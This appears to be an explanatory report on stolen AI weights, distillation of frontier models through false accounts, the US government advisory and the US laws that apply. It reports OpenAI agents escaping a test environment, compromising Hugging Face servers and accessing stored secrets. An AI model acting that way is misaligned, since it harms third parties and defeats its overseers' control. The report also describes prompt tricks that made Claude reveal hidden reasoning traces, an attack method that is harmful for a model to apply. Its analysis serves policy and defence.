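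The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds and runs its data centres. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file an improved version. A company can hire an engineer who brings stolen files without having asked for the files or used them.

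The suits, unlike the Ding case, point to the risk of theft between American companies. Officials mostly discuss theft of AI intellectual property as a contest between the United States and China, but an engineer who wants to take a method to a better-paid job can often find one nearby. The developer may lose just as much as if the secret had gone to China, but a government team would have little reason to treat the case as urgent because the secret stays with another American company.

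### Why are so few thefts of weights known?

There may have been few thefts of AI models. Until about 2023 hardly any model was worth an elaborate theft, and since then rivals have had easier options. They can download an open-weight model, hire people who know the methods or question a closed model through its public interface. If the Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of mass querying already had the weights of Claude or GPT, they would have had little need to obtain and run large numbers of accounts to collect answers. That suggests those companies did not have up-to-date copies, but it does not rule out theft by an intelligence service that keeps the model to itself.

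The second explanation is poor detection. Google, which has one of the largest security operations of any company, took nineteen months to discover uploads that its systems had recorded. Weights are much larger than PDFs, but a thief can send them slowly. All three leaks came to light because somebody put the files on the internet, which a state that wanted to use a model would avoid doing.

Owners may also stay silent about what they find. OpenAI, for example, did not publicly disclose a 2023 breach of its internal messaging system before the press reported it the following year. A company whose weights were stolen would have stronger reasons to say nothing, since investors and customers would want to know what the copy was worth and how it was taken.

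It is hard to say how much each explanation contributes. The shortage of cases is reasonable evidence against frequent, careless thefts by criminals, because some of those thieves would have published or sold what they took. But it is very weak evidence against a few careful thefts by states, because outsiders would see no sign of them.

### RAND's threat assessment

When there are few past incidents to study, analysts can instead examine what an attacker could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to reach a developer's weights, based on known attacks on other kinds of organisation and interviews with specialists in security and AI.

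These 38 attack vectors fall into nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code on a company's machines, using stolen passwords or undermining the system that controls who can open a file. Others involve getting into a building, tampering with a supplier's product, or bribing or pressuring an employee. A few are specific to AI. Attackers have already used many of the vectors against other targets, so the list is less speculative than the record of stolen weights might suggest.

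Nevo and colleagues then defined five classes of attacker by the resources that each could spend on a single operation.

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency or similar body | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
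| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

For each class, they estimated how feasible each attack vector would be. They also described five security levels, each a set of measures that would probably stop the attacker in the same row of the table. A company at the third level, for example, could probably stop a crime syndicate but not a determined state. They thought the fifth level was out of reach at the time and that a company would need help from national security agencies to get there.

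The levels give developers and governments a shared scale, but they rest on expert judgement. Nobody has counted how often attacks on AI developers succeed at each level, and there are too few known cases to estimate it. Ding was an insider, which places him in the third class, although he worked alone and with almost no budget. The NovelAI break-in may have required only an attacker of the first or second class. There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker of the fourth or fifth class taking a model's weights, but these attackers are also the best able to hide a theft.

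Developers' later disclosures suggest that the leading companies are somewhere in the middle of the scale. The Situational Awareness essay on laboratory security said in 2024 that Google DeepMind, by its own account, was still at the bottom of a similar scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protection for its newest model, with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not states that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders, so its goal was close to RAND's third level without quite covering it. Outsiders have no good way to check a company's description of its own defences. The Google case is a reason for caution, because a reader of Google's security policies in 2022 would probably have expected them to catch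 Ding.

### Is breaking in getting easier?

RAND measured attackers partly by the number of skilled people they could employ. That number would matter less if AI models could carry out intrusions by themselves, because a small group could then attempt what once took a larger one. Two pieces of evidence from 2026 suggest that this has begun, though neither is a known theft of model weights by a state.

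The first comes from simulations. The UK's AISI builds imitation company networks and has AI models attack them. One exercise has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

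No defenders were watching the imitation network, however, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. A frontier developer has staff who respond to alarms, and a thief who got in would still have to move a terabyte or more past them. AISI's result is therefore better evidence about poorly defended companies, including some suppliers and customers that hold copies of valuable files.

The second involved real companies. According to Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had got out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the systems Hugging Face uses to run its service. OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds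 of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). In computing, "secrets" usually means passwords and digital keys rather than trade secrets, but RAND lists stolen credentials as one of the routes to weights.

Part of the objection to the simulations does not apply to this incident, because both companies were real and one was a frontier developer. But the agents started inside OpenAI and had the use of its computing power, and an outside thief would have neither advantage. The incident also does not show how well the agents would have done against the machines that hold OpenAI's most closely guarded weights.

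The models that did best in these cases were closed, but attackers will soon have similar tools if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by only months. Successful thefts will not necessarily become more common, because defenders will have had the tools first. Attempts will probably become more common, and a developer that based its defences on how many skilled people a criminal group could hire in 2024 would have to plan them again.

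## How are models copied through their public interfaces?

Distillation requires a large number of a model's answers, but not a copy of its weights. American developers say Chinese rivals have collected well over 100 million such answers.

### From question to training data

Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the model that learns from its answers the student. A company might use a teacher to make its student better at repairing faulty software, because this ability is expensive to develop independently. Developing it independently usually requires reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. Most attempts fail, so the method uses a lot of computing power. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth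 in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distiller can instead buy successful solutions from the teacher without having to run the failed attempts.

The company then needs thousands of questions that call on the chosen ability, which it can produce by varying one template. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the gist of one such prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that once, but Anthropic was receiving tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

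Other distillers take their questions from existing material. Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also accuses the electronics company Xiaomi of saving its customers' conversations and sending the requests in them to Claude. Such requests are varied and realistic. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one of its models partly to gather more of them.

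The most useful replies include a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. The working for a mathematics problem shows the student model how to approach similar problems, while the answer alone teaches it little beyond that answer. Anthropic therefore withholds Claude's raw trace and returns a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

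Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so distillers there usually go through resellers that run large pools of false accounts. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Some resellers also record the traffic they relay and sell the transcripts. A distiller who buys these does not need to query the teacher model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company SenseTime of training on purchased transcripts.

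The distiller next discards bad answers. It can run the repaired software to see whether it works, check mathematical results against known solutions, or use a strong model to grade the rest. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages. On a much larger scale, Z.ai allegedly passed 770,609 exchanges through Claude in ten days to clean up reasoning traces it had already taken.

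### What the student learns from the answers

The company now has pairs of questions and answers. It shows the student a question and measures how likely the student would have been to write the teacher's answer, word by word. It then adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely. For one pair, training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)]

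Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the words of the teacher's answer, and θ stands for the student's weights. Each p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next word, given the question and the words before it. With natural logarithms, a word adds 2.3 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, 0.7 at 50%, and nothing at 100%. Developers use the same formula to train models on ordinary text, so a distiller needs no special software.

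A developer that distils its own model can learn more from each answer, because it can see the probability that the original model (the teacher) gave to every possible next word. If the teacher gave "car" a probability of 60% and "vehicle" 35%, the new model (the student) can learn both figures. The loss at each position in the answer is −Σ q(v) log p(v), where q(v) is the teacher's probability for the word v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher produced, and so needs more answers to learn the same thing.

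The teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The student may then find solutions that the teacher never wrote.

### Extracting the weights themselves

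None of this reveals the teacher's weights. A different technique can recover them from answers, but so far only a small part. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) obtained the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

Before a language model chooses a word, it summarises the text so far as a list of numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce a score for every word in the vocabulary. In OpenAI's ada model, the list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 words. Because all 50,000 scores are calculated from the same 1,024 numbers, they cannot vary independently. An attacker who collects the scores for a few thousand different prompts can use standard linear algebra to count the independent patterns in them, which gives the length of the list.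 The same calculation recovers the table, except that the attacker cannot tell which of many mathematically equivalent versions the developer uses.

Carlini and colleagues found the length of the list for babbage (2,048) and for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack needed detailed information about the scores, which the interfaces provided at the time. OpenAI and Google have since restricted that information.

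The technique yields an exact copy of the last layer, which cannot run without the others. In a model with a trillion weights, a last layer of 8,000 by 100,000 numbers would be less than 0.1% of the total. Distillation produces a working model without copying any of the original weights, and it is what officials mean when they use "model extraction" for the recent campaigns.

### What the developers allege

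In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek's employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. In the same month, Google described an attack that sent Gemini 100,000 queries, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026).

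Anthropic has published by far the most detail. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered a further accusation in June. Anthropic's September figures were much higher.

| Anthropic's report | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
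|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
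| September 2026 | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Not given | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds.

The totals overstate how much training data the companies gained, because an exchange is not always a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model, and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected customers, which may account for part of the jump in its exchanges from 150,000 to 12.1 million.

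Anthropic explains in general terms how it identified the companies. It compared network addresses, payment methods and the technical details attached to requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, so the switch proves little by itself. The link to specific researchers would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it.

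Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's accusations, because it has not published the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, which it says its distillation findings support. Still, its accusations are specific enough for the companies to rebut. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had not responded to AP's questions about similar charges from the US government when AP published *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* in September.

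### Does the government's advisory stand up?

The NSA, CISA and FBI published those charges on 8 September 2026. They named all the companies in Anthropic's two reports except Xiaomi and SenseTime, and added StepFun. The agencies wrote that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

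The agencies published their conclusions but not the data behind them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made the same complaint in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to protect their sources, but readers can then judge the advisory only by the details they can check, and several of these are wrong or unclear.

The clearest problem is in the section on DeepSeek, which lists American models that the agencies say the company used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. It later released new versions under both names, so the table also compares the main listed models with those versions.

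| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Original R1 (January 2025) | Updated R1 (28 May 2025) | V3.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Too late | Possible | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Too late | Hardly possible | Possible |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Too late | Too late | Possible |
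| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Too late | Too late | Possible |

V3.2 could have used every model on the list, but the earlier updates to V3 came out before Sonnet 4.5. No version of R1 could have used them all, because DeepSeek last updated it before Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out. The dates of the campaign are also wrong whichever version is meant, since nobody could have queried GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Perhaps the drafters combined a year of activity under the two best-known names and gave an end date that was too early.

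The agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But that figure is for the original V3, and the only listed models that existed when DeepSeek trained it were versions of GPT-4. Any data DeepSeek took from Claude, Gemini or Grok models released in 2025 could not have made the original V3 cheaper.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it, run it and train on its answers without an account. The agencies therefore seem to have listed every American model they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not that use broke any rules.

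The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, however, reported that Moonshot's requests went mostly to Claude's Opus models. Anthropic does describe an attempt to copy Fable, but by Z.ai, which gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies did not explain the difference, though they may know something that Anthropic did not publish.

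These faults make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one. An official who wanted to sanction DeepSeek for training R1 on GPT-5, for example, would have no case. But the faults do little to weaken the broader claim that Chinese companies have trained on American models at scale, which other evidence supports. For the article in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe the practice openly. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Such papers do not support the claims about false accounts, for which the public still depends mainly on Anthropic. The agencies may have relied on Anthropic's information too.

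The evidence on the Chinese government's role is thinner. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. Anthropic's findings count against close state control. One request that Moonshot forwarded to Claude came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted surveillance footage of a person analysed. A government directing the campaign is unlikely to have wanted such material on an American company's servers. The government could still have known that the companies were distilling American models.

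### China's reply

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The ministry accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but also offered talks. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

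The ministry mainly argues that the United States applies a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. This argument is weak where the Chinese models are open-weight, because their developers chose to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models without permission. The argument is strongest for cases like GPT-oss-20b, an open American model that the agencies listed as if using it were suspicious.

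The spokesperson complained that American companies' geographical restrictions are unfair, but did not address the false accounts, stolen payment cards or hidden forwarding of customers' requests. At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing specific.

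Few Chinese researchers think it is wrong to train on American models, according to Hindustan Times, because American developers built those models from text taken freely from the internet. Some people outside China also find the American position awkward. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and publishers are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. These may be fair criticisms of the developers' moral standing, but they are irrelevant to whether Chinese companies opened accounts under false names.

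### How much does a distiller gain?

In experiments, small models have improved a lot after training on a stronger model's output. A study published in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* tested a small DeepSeek model that had learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. Its score on a popular mathematics test had risen from 14.6% to 45.8%.

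DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compared distillation with reinforcement learning. The company took an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the reinforcement-learning copy scored 47% and the distilled copy scored 73%, not far below R1's 80%. For a model of that size, distilling a stronger model cost less and worked better than reinforcement learning.

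A distiller may not need much data either. *s1*, a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, showed that training on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model raised a similar Qwen model's score on the same kind of problems from 27% to 50%. So even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could matter if they were well chosen. Anthropic says its unpublished research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, and that the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges barely mention, including biology and hacking.

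These results are hard to apply to the largest models. In the experiments, the student was much weaker than the teacher, was trained on full reasoning traces and was tested on questions whose answers a computer can check. A Chinese developer's best model is already strong, so it gains less from each answer, and the developer has to use whatever traces it can get. Long tasks in which a model must recover from its own mistakes are also harder to learn by imitation, because the teacher's record mostly shows what to do after the teacher's own decisions.

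The White House has also been cautious about the gains from distillation. According to Axios, its April 2026 memo said distilled models "appear to match" American abilities and warned that their makers should have little confidence in the models' reliability. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Both accounts fit CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind the frontier than its maker's chosen tests suggested.

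Officials and researchers disagree about how much of China's recent progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. But scale shows only how much the companies used answers from American models, and doesn't show how much worse their own models would have been without them.

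The Hindustan Times article puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the gap could almost double without distillation. On those figures, distillation narrows the gap by somewhat less than three to six months. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) calls distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and lists it beside smuggled chips, espionage and China's own talent and computing power. Both judgements are informed guesses, since nobody outside the companies can train the same model with and without answers from American models.

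The Chinese company ByteDance is running something close to that experiment. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He thought distillation could keep a company close to the frontier but would rarely take it further. The researchers in Shanghai had similarly warned in 2024 that heavy reliance on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

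Anthropic's new defences may soon provide better evidence of how important distillation is. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect from it by 90 to 99%, possibly at a cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue, but it does not expect the effect to last indefinitely. If other American developers achieve similar reductions and Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, distillation must have been less important than the US government believes.

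## Which laws apply when a model is stolen?

A developer has strong legal claims against someone who steals its model's weights, but weaker ones against a rival that distils the model through false accounts, because American law protects secrets and computers much better than the model outputs a developer sells. Five federal laws matter most.

| Law | What a prosecutor or owner must prove | Maximum penalty |
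|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years and $5 million; for an organisation, the greater of $10 million and three times the secret's value to it |
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The defendant knowingly did the same with a secret related to a product or service in commerce, meaning to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intending or knowing that this would injure the owner | 10 years and a fine; for an organisation, the greater of $5 million and three times the secret's value to it |
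| Civil trade-secret action (18 U.S.C. 1836) | The defendant acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret and knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained it by improper means | No prison; a court order and damages, plus up to twice the damages again if the conduct was wilful and malicious |
| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. 1030) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access allowed, and obtained information | One year for a basic first offence; five if the motive was commercial gain or the information was worth over $5,000 |
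| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | The defendant used interstate or international communications in a deliberate scheme to obtain money or property through a significant lie | 20 years and a fine; 30 years if the fraud affects a bank |

The maximums apply to each count, but judges often impose far less. Ding, for example, received less than a year for seven counts of theft.

Fines for organisations can be very large because they depend on the secret's value, which includes the research costs the thief avoided. A company that stole a model that cost $200 million to train, roughly the reported figure for Gemini Ultra, could be fined three times that cost, or $600 million.

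The trade-secret laws also apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if any act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. Copying files from an American server would count as such an act.

### The developer's own security as evidence

Each of the three trade-secret laws requires an actual secret, although a prosecutor can also charge an attempt or a conspiracy. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to protect the secret, and it must not be easy for others to discover by proper means.

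The owner also has to identify the secret. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that courts want to know precisely what is secret in an AI system and why secrecy makes it valuable. It cites a January 2026 ruling in which a judge permanently dismissed a trade-secret claim by Rebecca Trinidad, a ChatGPT user who accused OpenAI of taking her "protocols and frameworks" for AI development. A developer can easily identify a file of weights, but may find it much harder to separate a secret training method from what engineers in the field already know.

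Whether measures to protect a secret are reasonable depends on the secret's value and the cost of protecting it, and the measures do not have to be perfect. To show that the measures were reasonable, prosecutors present access lists, confidentiality agreements and monitoring records. In the Ding case, they described Google's logs of file uploads and its badge alarms.

The defence can use the same records to argue the opposite, so a developer's frank internal report on its weaknesses may help the defendant. The defence may also ask for an audit whose recommendations managers rejected, or look for evidence that hundreds of employees could open files they did not need.

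Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its new protections did not aim to stop states that target the company specifically. That probably would not defeat a claim, because few private companies could stop such an attacker. A developer that called a model dangerous and then kept its weights behind ordinary office security would find it harder to win a claim.

Security records also affect how long an owner has to sue. The limit is three years from the day the owner discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. In the Ding case, Google left records of the theft unread for nineteen months. If a developer left such records unread for several years, the defendant could argue that the developer had sued too late.

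### Four cases

| Law | An employee copies weights | A foreign service breaks in | A customer leaks a copy | A company distils through false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Doubtful without proof of intended benefit to a foreign state | Strong if investigators can identify the service | Weak | Weak: doubtful secret, little proof of a state's role |
| Theft of trade secrets | Strong | Strong | Doubtful: the leaker may have sought no economic benefit for anyone | Doubtful: ordinary answers are not secret |
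| Civil trade-secret action | Strong | Weak: foreign states are largely immune from suit | Strong if the contract required secrecy | Doubtful: ordinary answers are not secret |
| Computer intrusion | Weak if the employee had permission to open the files | Strong | Weak: the customer had the copy lawfully | Plausible once the developer has blocked the company |
| Wire fraud | Plausible if the employee lied to get or keep access | Plausible if the intruder deceived someone | Weak unless the customer lied to get the copy | Plausible: the company lied about who it was |

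When an employee steals a model, the copying is usually easy to prove if the developer kept logs, and the employee has normally signed a confidentiality agreement. The theft law covers copying with the required intent, even if the employee never uses the copy. Economic espionage is harder to prove, as prosecutors found in the Ding case.

The intrusion law is little help here. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court cleared a police officer of computer intrusion after he took money to search a police database. Because he had permission to use the database, his improper motive did not make the access unauthorised. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to open the weights does not break this law by copying them for a rival, though one who borrows a colleague's password to open them might.

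A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a developer's network clearly lacks authorisation and clearly acts for its government. Wire fraud law may also apply if the intruder tricked an employee into giving up a password, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property since *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). The difficulty is proving which agency did it and then arresting anyone.

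A customer with access to a model may leak it, as happened to Mistral in 2024. If the contract requires secrecy, breaking it counts as improper means, and the developer has a good civil claim. A prosecutor would also have to show that the leaker intended someone to benefit economically. Someone who posts weights to impress an online forum may not intend that, although people who download the model save the price of using it.

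Publication also ends the weights' secrecy, which no verdict can restore, and the developer will then struggle to stop strangers from using them. Copyright would be more useful at that point, because it continues after publication and applies to everyone.

### Does copyright protect weights?

Copyright protects the original work of a human author. It covers the code that a developer's engineers write, but an automated calculation produces the weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by an AI system, a federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Tiwari, *Learning or Extraction?*, 2026).

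The case against copyright in a model's weights seems stronger, though US law has not settled the question. A developer could argue that its engineers chose the data, the architecture and the training process, much as a photographer chooses the subject and lighting before a camera records the picture. But nobody chose any of the billions of individual numbers, and copyright does not cover methods or processes.

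Owners have relied on copyright anyway. After its Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta filed a copyright complaint with GitHub, a code-hosting website, which took down a program that downloaded the weights. A website can comply with such a complaint without a judge deciding whether the copyright exists.

### Is distillation illegal?

Courts have not directly decided whether distillation breaks federal trade-secret law, according to the lawyer Sarah Tishler in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Tiwari calls the practice "not obviously illegal", for example when a competitor pays for access, keeps valid accounts and respects usage limits. The campaigns Anthropic describes are easier to attack in court, because the companies allegedly used false accounts and stolen payment cards.

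Copyright offers little help, since a model's answers usually lack a human author. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues against extending copyright to these answers, because that would give developers control over text they did not write. Even if copyright did cover them, a distiller might claim fair use, an exception that permits some copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on lawfully obtained books was fair use. A Chinese company could cite that ruling in its defence, although a court might be less willing to accept the argument from someone building a direct competitor.

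Contract law is more straightforward, since the main developers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. But a contract binds only the person who accepted it. As Tiwari notes, a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may have broken no agreement with the developer. Even if the developer won, it would have to collect damages from a company in China.

#### Can an answer be a trade secret?

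*Compulife Software v. Newman* is developers' best precedent against the objection that they cannot call something secret after selling it to anyone with an account. The defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get a single quote, but the appeals court accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a secret and that using a bot to collect so many quotes could be improper. In 2024, it confirmed that this collection was improper.

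Compulife is an imperfect comparison for distillation because its rivals obtained part of the secret database itself, while a distiller who collects 43 million answers obtains no weights. Tiwari adds that Compulife had given the public only implicit permission to look up quotes, whereas a paying customer has express permission to query the model. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim over the distillation campaigns, as developers had described them by July 2026, is very unlikely to succeed.

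A distiller can also argue that it merely studied a product on the market. Federal law permits reverse engineering, or working out how something was made by examining it. The legal newsletter article *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* responds that this defence protects someone who owns a product outright, while an API customer has only a conditional licence. It also argues that false accounts and disguised traffic count as improper means. That may well be right, but a developer must still show that the distiller used those means to obtain a secret.

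Hidden reasoning traces may qualify as a trade secret. Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers obtained complete non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing so. If Anthropic can prove that, its best trade-secret claim would concern the traces rather than Claude's ordinary answers. The defence would probably argue that the traces were not reasonably protected if prompts could get Claude to reveal them.

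#### Can breaking the terms of service be a crime?

Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough for a computer-intrusion charge. After *Van Buren*, prosecutors need to show that the defendant got past a restriction on access, not just that it misused access it already had. Tiwari therefore sees little use for the intrusion law against a distiller with a valid subscription.

Courts treat getting round a block differently. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company broke the intrusion law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. The court said that breaching the terms of use would not have been enough by itself. Sokhansanj also points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public website to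 reach protected records.

A developer that wants to use these precedents should tell the company in writing that its access has ended. A company that then returns through false accounts has a poor excuse. But *Cuomo* fits stolen logins better than it fits new accounts under invented names. A company that used a reseller may also claim it did not know how the reseller got access.

Wire fraud may be the better charge. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor who lied to win public painting work in Philadelphia, and held that prosecutors did not have to show that he meant to cause a financial loss. A distiller in China that lies about its identity and pays full price could be in a similar position, since Anthropic would have refused to sell to a company there. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers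 are property.

In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump told prosecutors to give priority to AI-facilitated cybercrime under the intrusion, wire fraud and identity fraud statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "AI-facilitated cybercrime" most naturally means crimes committed with AI, so it is unclear whether the priority extends to distillation.

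### Penalties without an arrest

Most of the accused distillers are outside the reach of American police, but the government can restrict their business without a trial.

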